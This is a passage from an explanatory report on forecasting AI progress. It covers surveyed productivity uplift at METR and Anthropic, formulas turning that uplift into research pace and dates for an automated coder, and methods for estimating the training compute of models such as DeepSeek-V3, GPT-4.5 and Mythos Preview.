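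METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they know about the earlier overestimates and have corrected for them. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR also looked closely at the seven people who answered at least 10× to two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought even that person's gain was more in quantity than in value.

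The survey has selection problems. METR found participants on GitHub, in academic directories, on X and through its staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Those who finish a long questionnaire about AI probably have stronger views on it than most people. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that people meant what they said. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used Claude to estimate the salaries and the question was hypothetical.

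### Whether the trend survives the bias

A forecaster who only wants to know how fast uplift is growing may not need its true level. If people always overstate their productivity by the same factor, that factor cancels when she divides one year's answer by the previous year's. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated a value of 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, an increase of 54 percent. The increase would be the same if the true figures were half as large.

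This works only if the bias is a constant factor. METR's trial measured the bias in percentage points of working time, and a bias that is constant in those terms has a different effect. Someone who reports a 2× speed-up believes that work takes 50 percent of the time it took without AI. If the true figure is 40 points higher, the work takes 90 percent of the old time, and the real speed-up is 1/0.9, or 1.11×. The next table applies both kinds of bias to three of the reported figures. The factor of 1.5 also comes from the trial, in which developers believed they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI but actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed.

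| Reported | True figure if people overstate by a factor of 1.5 | True figure if they overstate time saved by 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.87× | 0.86× |
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.11× |
| 4× | 2.67× | 1.54× |

The two corrections nearly agree when the reported multiplier is low, but they differ widely at 4×. A rise in reports from 2× to 4× is a doubling under one correction and a 39 percent increase under the other. The 1.54× figure is almost the same as Greenblatt's guess for Mythos, but he reached his guess differently, so the match may be a coincidence. Both corrections also assume that errors in reports about time carry over to reports about value or general productivity, which nobody has tested.

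The trials offer a rough check on the survey trend for 2025. Measured productivity rose from 0.84× in the early estimate to between 1.04× and 1.2× in the late ones, an increase of 24 to 43 percent in less than a year. METR's survey respondents reported an increase of 54 percent over a full year. The developers and tasks differed, and the later trials probably missed the largest gains, but the surveys don't seem to have exaggerated growth by much in that period. This is some evidence that surveys overstated productivity by a roughly constant factor while uplift was still small.

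The bias may grow over time, because as AI makes more kinds of low-value work easier, people do more of it, and the gap between speed and value widens. Greenblatt's guesses are consistent with this. He put the serial labour acceleration at about 1.3× for Opus 4.5 and 1.55× for Mythos, an increase of 19 percent, while the typical figure in Anthropic's surveys doubled from 2× to 4×. If he is right, most of that apparent growth came from changes in the surveys and in how people answered them. Greenblatt didn't measure the acceleration either, but he based his guesses on conversations with Anthropic employees as well as the published numbers.

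Measuring a trend also requires the same people to answer the same question about different times, which Anthropic's cards don't provide. METR's two figures for value meet this requirement, but respondents recalled the first one a year later, and memory can be unreliable. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for the company's staff, also asked people to look back 12 months. They chose how much of their work had involved AI from bands 20 percentage points wide, so someone whose share rose from 41 to 59 percent would have ticked the same box twice. METR's recalled figure of 1.3× agrees with the speed-up of about 32 percent that developers in its trial had expected in early 2025. People seem to have remembered fairly accurately what they believed at the time, even though the belief was wrong.

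METR's respondents predicted 2.5× for March 2027, a 25 percent increase and less than half the growth they reported for the previous year. METR would like to survey the same people again then and compare their answers with that prediction. It also recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about gains across the whole staff, because they may judge these more soberly than the staff do. Greenblatt likewise would rather ask a few people who understand the different meanings of "uplift" than an unbiased sample of people who don't. For its next survey, METR suggests taking away some participants' AI tools for a month to better test what people say AI is worth to them.

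## Turning reported speed-ups into dates

Once a forecaster has chosen a figure for how much AI helps a company's staff, she can calculate how much that help speeds up AI progress, as Ryan Greenblatt did for Mythos Preview in April 2026. She can also extrapolate the figure until it is high enough for AI to replace the company's engineers, which gives a date for the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project did this in August.

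### From faster staff to faster progress

In the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4× figure, Greenblatt uses this formula:

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Research speeds up by a factor of L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a company would do research X times as fast if its staff worked X times faster and had X times the computing power. AI assistance raises only L. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

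Research is only part of AI progress, since models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and more productive researchers don't make that happen sooner. Greenblatt credits about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to bigger training runs:

overall pace = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

Research that goes 2.15 times as fast therefore gives an overall pace of about 1.75×. To double the overall pace, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which requires L to be 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

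Greenblatt's own estimate of L was only about 1.55×, which gives an overall pace of 1.18×. That is close to the 15 to 20 percent speed-up Dario Amodei mentioned in February, although he was talking about earlier models.

The exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible as well, and says they make a big difference. The table also includes 0.25 for comparison with Anthropic's view.

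| Labour exponent | Overall pace if L is 4 | L needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.09× | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| 0.3 | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.25 | 1.28× | 39× |

Someone who took the 4× literally and used an exponent of 0.7 would conclude that Anthropic had already doubled its pace.

### Anthropic's tenfold claim

Anthropic made a similar calculation in the Mythos Preview card and also concluded that the overall pace had less than doubled. It estimated that a doubling would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the 4× it observed, or about 40×. In Greenblatt's formula, 40× labour would make overall progress more than five times as fast. For 40× to correspond to a doubling, the labour exponent would have to be ln 2.5 / ln 40, or about 0.25, which is below the lowest value Greenblatt mentions. Anthropic has not published the exponent it used. Greenblatt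 understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8× for a doubling, so Anthropic's figure is far above both public estimates.

Both sides could still be right if they mean different things by uplift. Greenblatt would accept the claim if Anthropic means that the pace will double when its staff survey reaches 40×. Suppose the true acceleration was 1.55× when the survey figure was 4×. Anthropic's 40× then falls between two estimates of what the survey figure will be when the true acceleration reaches 5.3×. The estimate is about 14× if the survey always overstates by the same factor, and about 190× if the exaggeration grows with the speed-up, so that the survey figure is always the true one raised to the same power.

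Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. Greenblatt's formula gives the speed at one moment and leaves out that each advance tends to take more effort than the last. Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, takes this into account. Suppose each year's worth of research progress takes 1.6 times as much effort as the year before. Bigger training runs still supply a third of a year's progress, so research has to supply two and a half times its normal yearly progress. That takes about 3.7 times the effort of a normal year (1 + 1.6 + 1.13), which in Greenblatt's formula requires 11× labour rather than 5.3×. The 1.6 is only an illustration, but at that rate diminishing returns can double the requirement and still leave it well below 40×.

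Anthropic may also think that a shortage of computing power limits research more severely than Greenblatt does. Economists often model such limits with a CES function (constant elasticity of substitution), which here would be

research speed = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is close to 0, this is the same as Greenblatt's formula. When ρ is negative, extra labour is worth less and less unless computing power grows with it. With ρ at −0.8, 40× labour almost exactly doubles the overall pace, as Anthropic says, while 4× labour multiplies it by about 1.5. Greenblatt thinks his formula is closer to the truth, but he trusts it only for increases of less than about 30×, so it may not hold at 40×.

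The two versions give fairly similar answers for 2026 but very different ones for later years. With ρ at −0.8, even infinitely fast researchers could not raise the overall pace above about 2.1× without more computing power, so automating research alone would never cause an explosion of progress. If Anthropic believes something like this, forecasters would want to know why. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model, even informally, or to let outsiders review it privately.

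Forecasters can reasonably accept that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace, since Greenblatt's main formula gives less than 2× even if they take the survey literally. They have much less reason to accept that a doubling was ten times further off.

### An estimate from code instead of surveys

A forecaster can also estimate L without asking staff how productive they are. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies about researchers' total output. He was giving his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

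In Kwa's simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only that work. Their overall output is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times what it was. The result stays between about 2.75× and 3.1× over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. It varies so little because Kwa starts from the amount of code people actually produced, which rose eightfold. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, people would have cut back on coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce that much code. That would have freed a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, people would have spent more time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same rise.

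The result depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3× and 2.7×. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the central value of 1.83 would put Anthropic's true increase in code output at about 4.4× and researcher output at around 2×. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent growth, since AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. Researchers may also write code that barely matters, because AI makes it easy or because they enjoy it. Kwa still thinks the speed-up from coding agents is probably above 2×, with 2.5× as a reasonable central estimate.

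In Greenblatt's formula, 2.5× gives an overall pace of about 1.44×. That is well above the 1.18× implied by his own estimate of L in April, but the code figures are from a later quarter, when staff had better models. The 1.44× figure is also compatible with Anthropic's July statement that Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Kwa expected a doubling at about 3.5×, rather than 5.3×, because he applied the labour exponent but left out the third of progress that comes from bigger training runs. His figure is for a doubling of research speed, while Anthropic's threshold applies to AI progress as a whole.

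He also pointed out that the threshold counts only AI's contribution. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, then under the formula, research effort would grow about fivefold before Anthropic had to declare the threshold crossed. Some of that effort would go to offsetting diminishing returns, so progress would speed up less than fivefold.

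### What Greenblatt would do if he believed 4×

If Greenblatt believed the 4× speed-up, his median for AC would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI matching people at AI research as a whole would move from five years away to about 2.5.

A faster pace alone could not bring AC that close. Going from the 1.18× implied by his own estimate to 1.75× would shorten four years to about 2.7, so the rest of the change has to come from having less progress left to make. The gap between his two medians would stay at about a year. So he would treat a 4× speed-up mainly as evidence about coding, and would still expect the rest of research to take time after that.

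A reader on Redwood Research's site pointed out that even serial labour acceleration is an imperfect measure. If people worked four times faster without AI, they still wouldn't write as much code as they do with it, because writing code by hand would still be relatively time-consuming. They would do more of other work instead. So two companies with the same L could differ quite a bit in how close they are to automated coding.

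### The three-parameter uplift model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project started using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, as its main way of dating AC. In the simple version of the model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution. The forecaster chooses the uplift today (U), the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles (d), and the uplift at which AC arrives (A). The time left is

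time to AC = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2× at the time and 20× at AC, with uplift minus 1 doubling every 5 months. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so AC would arrive around May 2028.

His estimate of 2× is a compromise. He treats 1.04×, the low end of METR's estimate for tools from late 2025, as roughly a lower bound. He also considered Anthropic's 4× and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7× for AI research labour as a whole; the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. The next table shows how the forecast changes if a forecaster uses one of the extremes instead. It counts from mid-August 2026 and keeps 20× as the uplift at AC.

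| Uplift today | Doubling time | Doublings left | Time to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 4× | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The forecasts in the top and bottom rows are almost three years apart, mostly because they start from different estimates of how much AI helps today. The bottom row's date is somewhat too late, since METR's estimate was already several months old in August. If uplift minus 1 had been doubling since the estimate was made, part of the 44 months would have passed by then.

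The model is most sensitive to uplift when uplift is low. Going from 1.04× to 1.2×, the range of METR's estimate, removes 2.3 doublings, or almost a year. Going from 4× to 5× removes only about two months, though staff would notice that change much more. The uplift at AC matters less. The project's full model estimates it at 32×, but Kokotajlo lowered it to 20× because AI can get coding done by less efficient methods than people use. Using 32× would add about three and a half months.

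The formula can also express the dispute over Anthropic's tenfold claim as a difference in time. With a 5-month doubling time, uplift takes less than three months to go from 4× to Greenblatt's 5.3×, but about a year and a half to reach 40×. It passes 20× well before 40×, so someone who accepted the claim and read the survey figure as coding uplift would expect Anthropic to be able to do without its engineers before AI had doubled its pace of progress.

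Greenblatt's formula puts the two events much closer together. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI makes coding 20 times as productive, Kwa's simplest model gives a labour acceleration of about 4.5×, and Greenblatt's formula gives an overall pace of 1.85×. A modest speed-up in the rest of the work would bring the overall pace to about 2×.

### Where the doubling time comes from

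Kokotajlo's doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys. For Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, some of the heaviest users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25×. For Mythos Preview, the average was 4×. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, or about 3.6 doublings. The project counted seven months between the two models, which gives a doubling time of about 2 months.

Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the project then used the date when an equally capable model would have appeared if Anthropic had stayed on the trend. With that date, the same 3.6 doublings correspond to about 12.5 months, or 3.5 months per doubling. This agrees with the Opus 4.7 card, in which Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend line.

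The correction is right if the jump was a one-off. Zvi attributed it to the model's size, and Opus 4.7 was back on the trend. But if Mythos Preview started a faster trend, the correction removes an acceleration that will continue. Opus 5 was above the old trend in July, which is some evidence for a faster one.

A bigger problem is that the surveys used different people and different averages. In the surveys between these two, the median was 2× for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Across all four surveys, uplift minus 1 rises from 0.25 to 1 in two months, stays at 1 for the next three months, and then triples in another two. A forecaster using only the middle two surveys would have found no growth.

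Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown a lot. That would be true if people always exaggerated the gain (uplift minus 1) by the same factor. But if they exaggerate the whole uplift by a constant factor, the doubling time changes. With an exaggeration of 1.2 times, the true figures would be 1.04× and 3.3×, and uplift minus 1 would have doubled almost six times instead of 3.6. With an exaggeration of 1.5 times, the first figure would be below 1, so uplift minus 1 would start out negative and have no doubling time. Because the series starts so close to 1, small errors in the first survey have a large effect on the estimated doubling time.

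Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months instead of 3.5, partly because Eli Lifland and Greenblatt both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. Greenblatt's guesses under his Redwood Research post, 1.3× for Opus 4.5 and 1.55× for Mythos Preview, allow a rough check. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.3 to 0.55 in the roughly four and a half months between the two models, a doubling time of around 5 months. The project's correction for Mythos Preview lengthens this to about 11 months. At that rate, starting from 1.55×, AC would be about four and a half years away, close to Greenblatt's median of four years at the time. His guesses are imprecise and cover all labour, not just coding, so the agreement may be partly luck. The result is nearly three years longer than Kokotajlo's 21 months, mostly because of the slower doubling. Starting from 1.55× instead of 2× adds only about four months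 at 5 months per doubling.

### Whether uplift leads to an automated coder

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked why a speed-up for programmers should indicate when a company could do without them. Suppose AI writes all the code but cannot choose what to build, so engineers spend a few minutes a day deciding. Their uplift could be 50×, but the company would produce nothing useful without them. Under the project's definition, AC would not have arrived, because the company would rather give up its AI than lose the engineers.

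A reply defended the method by arguing that AI is gradually taking over coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift shows how far this has gone. The first reader later thought the error could go in either direction. Managers might start giving work directly to AI well before programmers reach 32× uplift, or the best programmers might go far beyond 32× before any manager could replace them with AI. Evidence of people with no coding experience shipping software would test this better than another survey of engineers.

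The full model handles some of this by treating coding as many tasks of different difficulty. AI automates the easier ones first, and AC arrives when it can do them all. Uplift minus 1 grows almost exponentially while AC is far away, then faster as AC approaches. The model also allows for changes in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development. According to a reader who quoted the project's website, this method gives a median of October 2027 for AC, with a 10 percent chance by November 2026 and a 90 percent chance by May 2031. The median is about seven months earlier than the simple calculation with Kokotajlo's numbers, but the four and a half years between the 10 and 90 percent dates are a better guide to how precise the method is.

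### Time horizons and revenue

The project combines the uplift method with two others, each of which estimates how capable AI must be for AC. The older one, described earlier, extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length a forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but the project doubts that anyone knows which horizon to choose or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will speed up, which can change the date a great deal.

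The newer method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a gain of that size takes about a year at the recent rate of progress. The project extends this relation and guesses what a company's revenue will be when it has just reached AC. It expects revenue growth to slow, and its median for the current rate is five to seven times a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the required revenue would move the date by 14 to 17 months.

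Revenue is easy to observe but only indirectly related to coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than to train models. Readers of the post added that competition could keep revenue low even as models improved, and that customers' pilot projects and deals financed by suppliers could raise it even if the models did not improve.

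The project gives uplift the most weight, mainly because its members are less uncertain about how much uplift corresponds to AC than about what horizon or revenue does. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He says he guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and each method uses the same forecast of how fast capabilities will grow, so an error in that forecast would move all the dates together. The project admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters who had not seen one another's work.

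## Inferring training compute and methods from partial disclosure

Every method of forecasting when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive assumes some future pace of capability growth, and that pace depends on why past models improved. A company that got a much better model by using far more computing power to train it may not be able to repeat that increase soon. If the company instead found better training methods, or if AI made its researchers faster, its next models may also improve quickly. Developers rarely publish enough to tell these cases apart, so forecasters try to estimate a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

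### What each cause predicts

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend. Suppose that a milestone was four years away at the old pace when Anthropic announced the model. The time left depends on the reason for the jump:

| Reason for the jump | What happens next | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic used compute early that it would otherwise have used later | Slow progress until the old trend catches up | 48 months |
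| Anthropic found an improvement that it keeps but can't repeat | The old pace, from a higher starting point | 43 months |
| Something raised the pace to 1.86 times the old one for good | Continued fast progress | 23 months |

Using compute early gains Anthropic nothing in the long run, because training runs were going to get bigger anyway. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If Mythos Preview took five times as much compute as Opus 4.6, Anthropic fitted a year's growth into two months and was ten months ahead of the trend. If it then kept its training runs at that size for ten months, it would be back on the trend.

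A fivefold increase would explain only part of the jump. If bigger training runs account for a third of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, a ten-month lead in compute gives only about a three-month lead in capability. The other two months must have come from something else, which may or may not last.

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish their training compute, partly because consistent figures would let outsiders work out how much of the improvement in AI comes from scale and how much from new algorithms.

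### Counting operations

The standard estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6ND in total.

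N is often much smaller than the model's full size. Many models are mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of these. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

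6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times too high. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, and this calculation also leaves out the later stages of training, which took about 4 percent of the chip time. The result is probably within 10 or 20 percent of the true figure.

### Estimating from chips and time

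Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also describes a method that requires no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI says 30 to 50 percent is typical for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30 percent for language models but say they are uncertain.

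DeepSeek published enough to test this method against the first one. The main stage of training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. An H800 can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. At 30 percent utilisation, that gives 2.9 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit speed and 5.8 × 10^24 at the 8-bit speed. The 16-bit estimate is close to the first method's count of 3.3 × 10^24, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. It reached only about 17 percent of the chips' 8-bit peak, so a forecaster who knew the number format and assumed a typical utilisation would have overestimated the compute by a factor of nearly two. Forecasters have much less information about closed models.

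### The 5.6 million dollar figure

DeepSeek also estimated that the training cost $5.576 million, by multiplying the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It stated that this figure covered only the "official training" and left out earlier research and trial runs. Many readers still took it for the cost of developing DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is still quoted without its conditions. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the model cost-efficient by comparing $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison would be valid only if both numbers covered the same kinds of spending. The figure's source has also been wrongly disputed. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which proposes an automatic way to check AI-written research, includes a fact-check in which a model's output wrongly stated that the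 figure did not come from DeepSeek's paper, where it appears in a table.

The final training run is usually a small part of a leading developer's spending. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute that year and that the main training stage of GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, which would be 4 percent of that amount. The $5 billion comes from press reports and the $200 million is partly a guess based on the cost of a competitor's model, but the final run would still be a minor expense even if these figures were far off.

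DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million is evidence that a final training run can be cheap for a team that already knows what to run. The figure excludes the experiments needed to find that out, and their cost matters more for predicting how fast AI research can go. A forecaster who mistook $5.6 million for the full cost of developing the model would conclude that hundreds of organisations could do the same, and might expect many more competitors and faster progress.

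### GPT-4.5 and a deleted sentence

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size or the amount of data used to train it. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) did say in one sentence that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" but was the company's largest language model and improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". OpenAI soon published a version of the card without that sentence, as Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* pointed out.

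The efficiency claim was hard to use even before OpenAI deleted it. It could mean that OpenAI now needed a tenth of the compute to reach a given level of performance, or it could be a clumsy way of saying that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If both were true, matching GPT-4.5 with GPT-4's methods would have taken about a hundred times GPT-4's compute. The deletion doesn't clarify the claim, since OpenAI might have removed the sentence because it was wrong or just because it was bad publicity.

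Interconnects estimated that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, based on five times as many parameters and twice as much data, and warned of big error bars. But training compute depends on active parameters, which it put at about 600 billion for GPT-4.5 and 200 billion for GPT-4. Three times the active parameters and twice the data give a sixfold increase, not a tenfold one. A remark by OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, is better evidence for a tenfold increase. He said the team had been "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips to get enough compute.

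Prices are a much weaker guide to training compute. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 15 times GPT-4o's earlier price of $5, 30 times its later price of $2.50, and only 2.5 times GPT-4's original price of $30. Models that could replace GPT-4 had become cheaper partly because they used fewer active parameters and partly because hardware and software had improved, so an estimate based on price depends on which earlier price the forecaster uses for comparison.

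Forecasters could not have predicted GPT-4.5's abilities from its training compute alone. It did worse on most of OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities than o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, the largest runs would have become more than 50 times as big in that period. Much of the progress must therefore have come from better methods.

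Companies sometimes reveal an upper limit on training compute when they correct someone else's mistake. After the writer Ethan Mollick published a post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that it was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Such a limit is more reliable than most outside estimates, but forecasters get one only if someone has publicly overestimated the compute.

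### Why GPT-5 probably used less

Epoch AI considers it very likely that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern.

Epoch AI's explanation starts from the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge dataset. Post-training then makes it useful, partly through reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason. Until 2024, companies typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that with these techniques a company could cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten and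 get the same performance. In its example, a company could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI had while competitors were ahead of it in coding. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

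The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI is unsure how much OpenAI's desire for a model that was cheap to run influenced the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* offers weak support for the explanation, since it lists the GPT-5 models as successors to GPT-4o, o3 and several smaller models but not to GPT-4.5. The support is weak because the list shows which product replaces which, not how OpenAI trained them.

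Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, although some people took GPT-5 as a sign that larger training runs had stopped paying off. OpenAI's spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the company had not yet combined the new methods with a very large model. Unlike Mythos Preview, which may have used up some future growth in compute, GPT-5 left room for more.

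GPT-5 also shows that progress from better methods can be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Another tenfold increase would make the whole training run more than five times as large, and companies can't afford that every four months. A forecaster who attributed the gains of 2025 to better methods, and therefore expected them to continue at the same pace, would have missed this limit.

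### Guesses about Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, forecasters had to start from how much hardware Anthropic owned or rented. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before the announcement, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had trained the model with about 10^27 operations. After further thought, he lowered this to perhaps 5 × 10^26. A commenter on the piece made a similar calculation and got 1.3 × 10^27.

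| Assumption | Greenblatt | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 chips in use | about 167,000 | 300,000 |
| Peak speed per chip (8-bit) | 1.3 × 10^15 per second | 1.3 × 10^15 per second |
| Training time | 3 months | 3 months |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Greenblatt's estimate uses a third of the chips in a data centre that Amazon had built. None of its inputs comes from Anthropic's description of how it trained Mythos Preview, and small changes to them add up to a large difference in the result. Using a sixth of the chips for two months at 30 percent utilisation gives 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while using two thirds for four months at 50 percent gives 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 times as much. The calculation shows roughly how much compute Anthropic could have used, but it only suggests how much the training run took.

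Others tried to infer the model's size. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests 10 trillion parameters or more because the newest chips had made models of that size practical, but calls the idea highly speculative. The commenter on Greenblatt's post also estimated about 10 trillion, based on how much memory the machines have. A model is cheapest to run when its parameters fit in the memory of one group of closely linked chips, so a company will probably design models to fit the hardware it expects to have.

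Total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute unless one also knows how many parameters are active. The commenter assumed about one in eight. Another reader objected that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use only one in 20 or 30. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the first assumption gives 1.25 trillion active parameters and the second gives perhaps 400 billion. The two also disagreed about GPT-5's total size, which one put at 300 to 900 billion parameters and the other at about 2 trillion.

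Working backwards from the price gives an even less plausible answer. A commenter on *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions* calculated that a model with 1 trillion active parameters needs 2 × 10^18 operations to read a million tokens. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do this in about 11 minutes, at a cost of 65 cents. After allowing for profit and for running the model faster than is most economical, the commenter expected a price of about $2.60. Anthropic charged $25. Taken literally, that implies about 10 trillion active parameters. The same discussions assume that a company gets the most from its compute with about 120 training tokens per active parameter, which makes the formula

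training compute ≈ 6 × N × 120N = 720 × N²

With 10 trillion active parameters, this comes to about 7 × 10^28 operations, more than 50 times the higher of the two hardware estimates. The commenter sensibly rejected that size. The high price more likely reflects profit margins or a shortage of chips.

To explain the jump, forecasters need the ratio of Mythos Preview's training compute to Opus 4.6's more than they need the absolute figure. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, so perhaps it has five times as many active parameters. If Anthropic trained both models on the same number of tokens, compute rose fivefold. If it also used five times as many tokens, compute rose 25-fold, which is two years of growth at the usual rate. Under the assumptions used earlier, the extra compute would put Mythos Preview between three and seven months ahead of the old trend. The observed lead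 is about five months, so compute might explain part of the jump or all of it.

*Over eight months of progress in two* points out that 10^27 operations is about in line with the industry's long-run trend. Greenblatt's revised guess would be below that trend. But the increase could have been unusual for Anthropic, and the article reports finding no reliable figures for the company's recent models. It says later models may return to a slower pace if extra compute caused the jump.

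Anthropic concluded from its interviews that people rather than AI made the advances behind Mythos Preview. Training compute may still have increased greatly, since those advances may have made a larger model worth training. Forecasters can't tell from Anthropic's conclusion how much scale and better methods each contributed.

The pattern of improvement across skills might be more informative. Greenblatt expected Mythos Preview to benefit mainly from more or better pre-training, and therefore to improve most on skills that reinforcement learning does little for. Gains concentrated in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, would have pointed to reinforcement learning. Outsiders can look for this difference in published scores, although most benchmarks test skills that are easy to check. METR later examined Anthropic's own data and found that compute did not explain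 the company's acceleration.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

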